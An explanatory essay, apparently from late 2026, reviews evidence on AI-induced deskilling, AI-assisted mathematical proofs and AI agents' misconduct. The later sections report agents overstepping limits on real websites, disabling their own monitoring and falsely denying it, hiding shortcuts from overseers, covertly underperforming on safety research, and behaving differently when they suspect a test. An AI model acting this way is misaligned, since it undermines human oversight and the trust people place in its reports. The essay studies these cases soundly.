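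These experiments give good evidence that people can learn less when an AI does the task they are meant to be practising, even if their work looks better at the time. They give much less evidence that the loss lasts. Contractor and Reyes and the 2023 study of beginners both tested people after a week, and neither found harm on average. However, Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who used AI for coursework did worse, and the effect lasted.

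Failing to learn a skill is also different from losing one. The Turkish pupils and the programmers were learning something new, so their results provide little evidence about experts, such as doctors who begin using AI after years of practice. Liu's participants already knew some fractions, but they may have scored slightly worse after ten minutes only because they had not warmed up.

Small losses could add up over years of daily use, or they could stay small because people who notice they are getting worse can practise, and schools can set more exams without AI. Scaling a ten-minute effect up to a whole career would assume that nobody responds in these ways. To measure the long-term effect, researchers would have to keep one randomly chosen group away from AI for decades, and the AI would have changed many times before they finished.

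*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a related gap between experiments, which can measure whether people are learning but only reach small numbers, and companies' records, which cover huge numbers of users but don't show what they learn. Records from teaching software come closer to doing both. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used logs from a commercial maths platform and concluded that generative AI had reduced both study time and learning. But it had no random assignment, and four of its authors work for the platform's owner.

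Decline across generations is harder still to test, because an experiment leaves everything around its participants as it was. The Turkish pupils still had a teacher who could do the maths, textbooks that people had written, and an exam that revealed the problem. "The Machine Stops" is about losing those as well, and researchers can't take them away from half of a society to test the effect.

A trial lasting several years could still answer part of the question. Researchers could randomly assign schools to different rules on AI, then follow the pupils into jobs where they have to find a machine's mistakes.

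## Observations of people who already rely on AI

An employer who wants to know whether AI has made staff worse at their jobs can rarely run an experiment like the one with the Turkish pupils. The usual evidence is a comparison of records from before and after the AI arrived, or of employees who use AI with those who don't. The first can mislead because other things may have changed too, such as doctors seeing healthier patients or programmers getting harder tasks. The second can mislead because, as in the surveys, people who choose to use AI may have been different from the start. But studies of working life cover experienced people doing their real jobs for months or years, which the experiments mostly left out.

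### Doctors looking for growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres in a trial began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares how well 19 doctors did without AI before and after its introduction. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations without AI in the three months after.

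This measure, called the adenoma detection rate, matters because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer. But nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find, so a lower rate could mean that doctors missed more of them or that their patients had fewer.

The mix of patients changed after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, because the centres used the free capacity to take more people with symptoms or earlier growths from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in the rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for everything, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined.

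Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also objected, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, that the doctors may have been tired or rushed because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less if they had also been doing screening examinations before the suspension.

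The fall was also uneven. The five women doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, so the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could explain the large falls at the two centres that started highest.

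Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, no better than they had done alone before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues see this as a sign that exposure to AI had lowered the doctors' unaided performance, which made the AI look more useful than it was. A simpler possible explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind closest to becoming cancer, stayed the same, but there were too few to conclude much from this.

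### Later studies of the same question

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial designed to look for deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma, so the Norwegian percentages below are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

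| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more with AI. They seem to have kept part of the gain, but that part disappears after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors barely changed, but the margin of error allows for a lasting drop of about five points, so the trial can't rule out a smaller loss than the Polish one.

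Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could disappear once the AI has gone. Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. For example, they might have started waiting for the AI's marker to appear, since an earlier study found that doctors' eyes moved over the image less when they had AI. A habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a patient examined on a day without AI would be no better off.

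In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed doctors in Japan for three years. Half the examination rooms had AI, and adenoma detection in the other rooms did not decline. However, doctors normally improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggests that AI may draw their attention to trivial growths. If so, a doctor's detection rate could hold steady while the examinations got worse. Another possible explanation is that the patients in the rooms without AI were sicker, since the researchers matched patients but did not assign them at random.

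*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, who worked on that study, say they meant it to generate hypotheses, and they want randomised trials. The evidence so far justifies checking how doctors perform without AI, but it is too weak to show that AI has made them worse.

### Office workers who check less

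Office work has no measure comparable to the adenoma detection rate, so researchers have asked people about their own thinking. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers, people who work mainly with information. All of them used AI at least once a week, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own skills reported more.

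The workers also described a change in the kind of thinking they did, which *Who Thinks First?* (2026) summarises as a move from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answers into their work, and from doing tasks to overseeing them. Some of their effort had therefore shifted to checking and supervising the AI. A person who checks an AI's figures carefully may be thinking as hard as the person who used to calculate them.

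Self-reports are good evidence of how work feels but poor evidence of how well people think, because people can't report mistakes they didn't notice. The Turkish pupils, for example, didn't realise how little they had learned. The link with confidence is also hard to interpret. Trusting the AI may make people careless, but people may also trust it most on easy tasks, which need little thought anyway. Microsoft Research, where several of the study's researchers work, later noted that people may review AI output less critically when they think the stakes are low. That is often a sensible way to save time, but it becomes a problem if they misjudge the stakes or if they needed the easy tasks as practice for the hard ones.

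### Handing over beliefs, values and decisions

In Ken Liu's "The Perfect Match", Sai lets an assistant choose his music, his food and his dates. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for milder and stronger versions of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It examined whether a conversation could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened next. After a first pass removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, another version of Claude rated this potential in each remaining conversation from none to severe.

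| What the person may hand over | A severe case | How often severe | Signs that harm had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Values | The person leaves moral judgements to the AI as a matter of course | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The person lets the AI make many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

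The last column also includes moderate cases, so its final figure is slightly higher than the one beside it. Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each category. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

In some conversations about romance, Claude wrote every message, chose the emojis and told the user how many hours to wait before sending. A few users asked whether to shower or eat first. Some users who sent a message Claude had written regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Anthropic stresses that Claude did not push people into this. Users asked what to do, and Claude told them instead of helping them decide.

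When users rated conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down, they gave a thumbs up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their own values, but people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still tended to rate their conversations favorably. A company that trained its AI only to get good ratings could therefore make the problem worse. Moderate and severe cases also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kind of user who leaves a rating may have changed.

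These rates are rough. The team checked the AI's ratings against human ones, and more than 95 percent were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". And when something is as rare as 1 in 6,000, a few false alarms among ordinary conversations can make up much of the total. But the count of actual harm is probably too low, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

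Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which holds the conversations, and outsiders can't reread them to check the ratings. The team did publish its instructions to the rating model, so other companies could repeat the study on their own chatbots, and the finding about thumbs-up ratings is unflattering to the product. The study doesn't compare the chatbot with people. Friends also call someone's partner toxic and dictate text messages, and nobody has counted how often they do it or how often people regret the advice.

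### Pilots, accountants and navigators

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies, even though the routine work kept them in practice. Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. In a 2016 experiment, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Pilots with little recent practice flew less precisely, and recent practice mattered more than the time since flight school.

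In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that some skills fade more than others. The pilots could still handle the controls and read the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. If this also holds for AI, people who rely on it may lose the judgement a job requires before they lose the manual skills.

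Losing skills through reliance on automation is a real danger, but other problems are easily mistaken for it. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, so the accident was at least partly due to a skill they had never learned rather than one they had lost.

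In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. It also made simulator training in manual flying compulsory, including flight without reliable airspeed. Medicine has no such rule for AI yet, but in one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that hospitals schedule regular practice with the AI switched off and measure doctors' performance with and without it. They argue that doctors who rely on AI may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmless as long as somebody can still cope when the AI fails.

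The clearest case of people forgetting skills at work involves accountants who had used an automated system, though not an AI one, for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, as Tapani Rinta-Kahila of the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki describes in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

Relying on satellite navigation in everyday life may also weaken spatial memory. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that drivers who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years after the first test, and those who had used it most in between had declined most. That sample is very small, and the drivers chose how much to use navigation, so the decline may have another cause.

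Sharma and colleagues consider it harmless for people with GPS to lose the ability to navigate by the stars, because the loss doesn't stop them from seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. The US Naval Academy, however, resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, years after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. Most drivers don't need this backup, but a navy does. The US Navy could restore the skill because it still had instructors and books.

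### How much of the fiction has happened

The loss of skill in Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" has happened on a small scale in the accountants' office. Some Claude users resemble Sai, and a few are less questioning than he is, since he at least wonders whether his cravings are his own. People who ask whether to shower or eat first resemble Forster's Vashti, who consults her Book of the Machine. But these cases are rare among a very large number of conversations, and nobody knows whether such people made decisions more confidently before they had a chatbot.

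None of these studies found the more frightening outcomes in the outsourcing stories, such as a whole profession losing its knowledge or people who, like those in Campbell's "Twilight", no longer care to learn. The accountants had forgotten their tasks, but accounting textbooks still explained them. Airlines noticed that pilots were out of practice and changed the training, whereas Forster's characters get used to each fault and stop complaining. But chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022, and most of the people in these studies learned their jobs without them.

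## What AI systems have done: expert-level discoveries and disobeyed instructions

In stories such as *The Terminator*, machines become cleverer than people, stop doing what people tell them, and want power. Any one of these could happen without the other two. By December 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and AI agents had repeatedly gone beyond their instructions on real websites. There is much less evidence that any of these systems wanted power.

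### Three proofs

Open problems in mathematics are a demanding test of intellect because a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had found, and a proof is either valid or not.

The most famous recent result concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number (there are 25 below 100), and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a condition that would tightly limit the estimate's error. The condition is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

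On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in an easier area, then steered it towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

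Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. The "permanent" is the sum of all the products formed by multiplying one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The "determinant" uses the same products but subtracts half of them instead of adding them. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through a grid of the numbers 1 to 9, which has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450. That takes only six products, but a grid of 20 rows and columns would take more than two quintillion. The determinant has a fast shortcut, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent has none that uses only addition and multiplication.

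Both companies proved him right. Anthropic showed that for a grid with n rows, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of (log n)^(4/3), apart from a constant in the exponent. A shortcut would have to keep the number of steps below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. That is impossible because n^k equals 2 to the power of k log n, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes k log n for any fixed k. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result the most important in his field so far that year. It does not settle P versus NP, the better-known question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Ordinary computers can do more with the digits of a number than add and multiply, so a shortcut might still exist for them.

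The third result is about transformations of space. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every transformation of a certain kind, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, similarly keeps the points of some smaller part within that part. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how hard this "invariant subspace problem" had been to solve. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that the answer was yes, then withdrew their paper when they could not repair a gap in the argument. Per Enflo, who had helped show in the 1980s that the answer is no for a broader class of spaces, posted a paper in 2023 arguing that it is yes in this case.

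On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a five-page paper by Claude that gives a transformation leaving no smaller part in place, so the answer is no. Claude built the transformation as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite spaces. While working on the problem, Claude read a construction from a related result by OpenAI's AI, published in October, and built on it to find the proof nine days later.

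| Result | What the companies released | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | About 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, with no paper | Alpöge chose the problem and guided Claude for months |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic's proof) | A 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of code | Researchers helped to improve the presentation |
| Invariant subspace problem | A five-page paper and code | Researchers read and confirmed the argument, and helped with the wording |

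The details of Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP release come from *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). People clearly did more for the Riemann proof than for the other two. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes makes a similar contrast in *Quanta Magazine* between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

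### How a computer checks a proof

All three proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any such proof by an AI. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? Does the code run? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

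The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four for Alpöge's proof. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people ran the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the library's statement, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The process took about a day.

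Some people had worried that an AI might exploit a bug in a proof checker's kernel instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026), who built one such checker, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

Lean can't check whether a paper written in ordinary language makes the same argument as the code. The two versions of the invariant subspace proof differ slightly, for example by a factor of two in one estimate, and Anthropic published a list of the differences. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reran the code through three checkers and also confirmed that the formal statement is about the right kind of space. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that found a larger mismatch, in which OpenAI's code for a problem about fluids did not correspond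 to its written proof.

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin has to take the Machines' conclusions on trust. Mathematicians can use proof-checking software such as Lean to confirm an AI's proof before anyone understands it. But this requires a precise statement and rules for deciding whether each step follows, and no similar tool exists for checking the kind of advice Asimov's Machines give about steel production.

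### Longer tasks, and tasks that still go wrong

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, they would grow tenfold in a year.

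A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that an employer can leave it alone for that long. Most of the tasks also involve software, and developers can train models more easily when a computer can check the answers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

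Results on other tasks are less impressive, and current models are not yet the ultraintelligent machine that I. J. Good described. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes to software on whether the person in charge of the project would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1 percent. Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, had general-purpose models control a simulated robot, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

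AI systems have still improved faster than well-informed people expected. Williams reports that superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These forecasts are a reason to be cautious about predicting that AI won't manage a particular intellectual task for decades.

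### What is left for mathematicians

Mathematicians had not expected to be among the first experts in this position. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the fluids problem, called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many say it has solved chess. People still enjoy chess, but nobody needs the result of a game for anything else, whereas engineers and physicists use theorems.

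In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes his reaction to VP ≠ VNP and hopes that his children will be glad to live in the world that results. The next day, OpenAI released a proof about the fastest possible way to multiply large grids of numbers, a question open since the late 1960s. Aaronson had not expected such a result to be much easier than P ≠ NP, and titled his post about it *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Tao was calmer, telling a packed hall at Harvard in November that the future was "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*.

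His optimism depends on what mathematics is for. Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, describes a view now common among mathematicians in *If math is more than proof* (2026). They hold that proof was always a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding, and that it is no longer a good stand-in when a machine can produce proofs nobody understands. He wants universities to give credit for new and compelling explanations much as they have for new proofs. Tao, in *Math 2.0* (2026), similarly wants AI to support the mathematical community and its understanding, and criticises the current emphasis on having AI solve open problems.

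The Riemann proof is an extreme case of a result without understanding. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a written version, which grew to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how far people have "digested" them. A proof about one set of equations for fluids is readable, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations has a clear strategy but needs rewriting, and the Riemann proof is the least digested.

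An answer that people have not yet understood can also do harm. On 3 September Tao (2026) gave the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. Solving it would barely change weather forecasting, and its value lay mostly in the ideas people might develop while trying. Tao feared that a mainly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of such ideas. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September.

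Some mathematicians have begun to work as interpreters, like the human scientists in Chiang's "Catching Crumbs from the Table". In October Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's proofs, which can be hard to follow and can leave out citations. Unlike the metahumans' findings in the story, a Lean proof is open to anyone with enough patience, and the invariant subspace paper is only five pages long. The barriers at present are length and bad writing, which better AI might remove. That would help people understand the results, but people would no longer be the only ones able to explain them.

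People also chose the problems. Riemann and Valiant posed theirs long before anyone could give them to an AI, and Alpöge had been interested in the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student. These results don't show whether an AI would have picked the same problems, or whether mathematicians would care about the ones it picked instead.

People and AI models already share the work of checking proofs. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models.

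#### Explaining a paper on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, the submissions are public, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

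The video is a sensible answer to outsourced thinking because it tests the author as well as the theorem. An author could still rehearse an AI-written script, so questions from a live audience would be a better test. Some theorists want a similar test in hiring. Lance Fortnow's post *How Will We Judge?* describes their proposal, under which hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

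### Agents that went further than anyone asked

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Williams recalls this passage and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, who called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The real proof came from a mathematician who worked with a model for months. It shows that an AI can do mathematics at this level without causing the disaster Bostrom described, though it doesn't refute him, because he was writing about a far more powerful machine. The evidence on disobedience comes from more ordinary tasks.

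In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

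Anthropic published a similar account in October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During testing and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

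In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* report that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

These reports show that agents exceed their instructions outside fiction. They can't show how often, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks went as planned, and the companies can only report what they noticed. The delays in Australia and Philadelphia suggest that companies don't always notice such cases quickly.

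#### Persistence or hostility

OpenAI has suggested that some of its cases may be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that an agent keeps working on a task after it should have stopped. This fits most of the published cases better than hostility does. An agent that wanted to hurt people would have little reason to limit itself to obstacles in the way of its work, and a tip that ends up in a spam folder does not look like an attack. Developers train agents largely by rewarding them for finishing tasks, so an agent may treat a restriction as one more difficulty to overcome, which would explain why Claude so often worked around restrictions.

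An agent's reasons for breaching a portal make little difference to the people whose medical records are in it, but they do affect the remedy. Clearer limits and training that rewards stopping should help with an agent that is too persistent, much as consistent orders might have saved HAL's crew in Clarke's novel. They would do much less against an agent determined to cause harm.

Over-persistence doesn't explain everything. In October OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that the company had no satisfying explanation. An agent might remove a monitor because it slows the work down or because the agent has something to hide.

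Training can also produce concealment by accident. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run that mistakenly penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts 61 percent less, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. The penalty can explain this without the model having planned to deceive Google.

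### Working badly on purpose

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, describes how the model GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during research on AI safety. After staff noticed this, researchers gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16 percent in the others. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work on the safety tasks, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it.

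Because the tasks were matched, the description most likely caused the gap. This makes the comparison better evidence than an incident report. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. In GPT-6 Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

The drop was associated with ethical doubts that the model expressed about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. So GPT-6 Astra may have been acting on something like a scruple. This is the closest thing in the 2026 record to disobedience in the ordinary sense, since the model seems to have had a reason for doing less than it was told and did not say so. It is worrying even if the reason was good, because people who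 use AI to make AI safer need to know when it has stopped helping.

Webrazzi's *Anthropic, Claude'un çalışmaları kasıtlı olarak sabote ettiği iddialarını reddetti* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies that Claude deliberately sabotages people's work, but acknowledges restricting some of the model's research abilities. A restriction chosen by the developer is not disobedience by the model, but users could find the two hard to tell apart, which is a good argument for announcing such restrictions clearly.

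### Tests that the model may recognise

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* gives some of the results behind this rating. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

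That is a large improvement if the model behaves the same way outside tests. But Mythos 5.2 produced text suggesting that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that in 96 percent of cases an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

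The suspicion was correct, and a model might behave equally well whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. But a good test result no longer shows this by itself, just as a driver who slows down near a speed camera reveals little about how they drive elsewhere. Incidents during ordinary use are therefore especially useful evidence, although they are harder to count.

Developers worry less about current AI systems than about future ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers current models low-risk but personally puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. The two views are compatible if he expects much more capable systems soon. Tests by outsiders such as the UK institute matter because Anthropic is assessing a product it wants to sell.

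### Access and ambition

Colossus and Skynet take control of weapons and keep it. Real agents have gained access that nobody meant them to have. That is a necessary step towards power, but people and programs also gain access for much smaller purposes. An over-persistent agent would probably use the access to finish its task and then stop using it, whereas an agent that wanted power would try to keep the access, hide it, or use it to get more.

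One break-in can't distinguish between these. A long record of what the agent did afterwards might, and the companies hold those records.

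## Economic evidence on plenty, work and who gains

Ten years after Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes made a forecast much like Harry Domin's. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written early in the Great Depression, he predicted that the standard of living in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. That requires income to grow by only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. Keynes thought the struggle to produce enough might be over by about 2030 if there were no important wars or increase in population.

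He expected the next problem to be psychological, because people had been trained "to strive and not to enjoy" and most would need some work to be content. He suggested sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week. He also warned of "technological unemployment", which happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but thought it would be temporary.

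### The missing fifteen-hour week

Keynes was right about output, despite a world war and a fourfold rise in the world's population. On the usual historical estimates, output per person is now four to five times its 1930 level in Britain and about six times in the United States. But the average working week is about 32 hours in Britain and 34 in the United States. British industrial workers did about 48 hours in 1930, so the British week has shrunk by roughly a third. Keynes had imagined a fall of more than two-thirds.

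One explanation is that most people did not get an equal share of the growth. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, mainly blames widening inequality, which made typical incomes grow more slowly than average output. Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* argues that the well-off took most of the gains after the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling.

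Inequality can't be the whole explanation, because a typical family today could afford a 1930 standard of living on far fewer hours, and many of the best-paid professionals work the longest weeks. In his essay, Keynes separated needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have, such as hunger, from needs that they satisfy only by being ahead of others. He thought the second kind might be insatiable, which could also help explain the long hours, although he did not expect it to keep people at work. People also want things that did not exist in 1930, such as antibiotics and cheap flights. And few employers offer a fifteen-hour week in a well-paid job, so workers who would accept less pay for more free time often can't get it.

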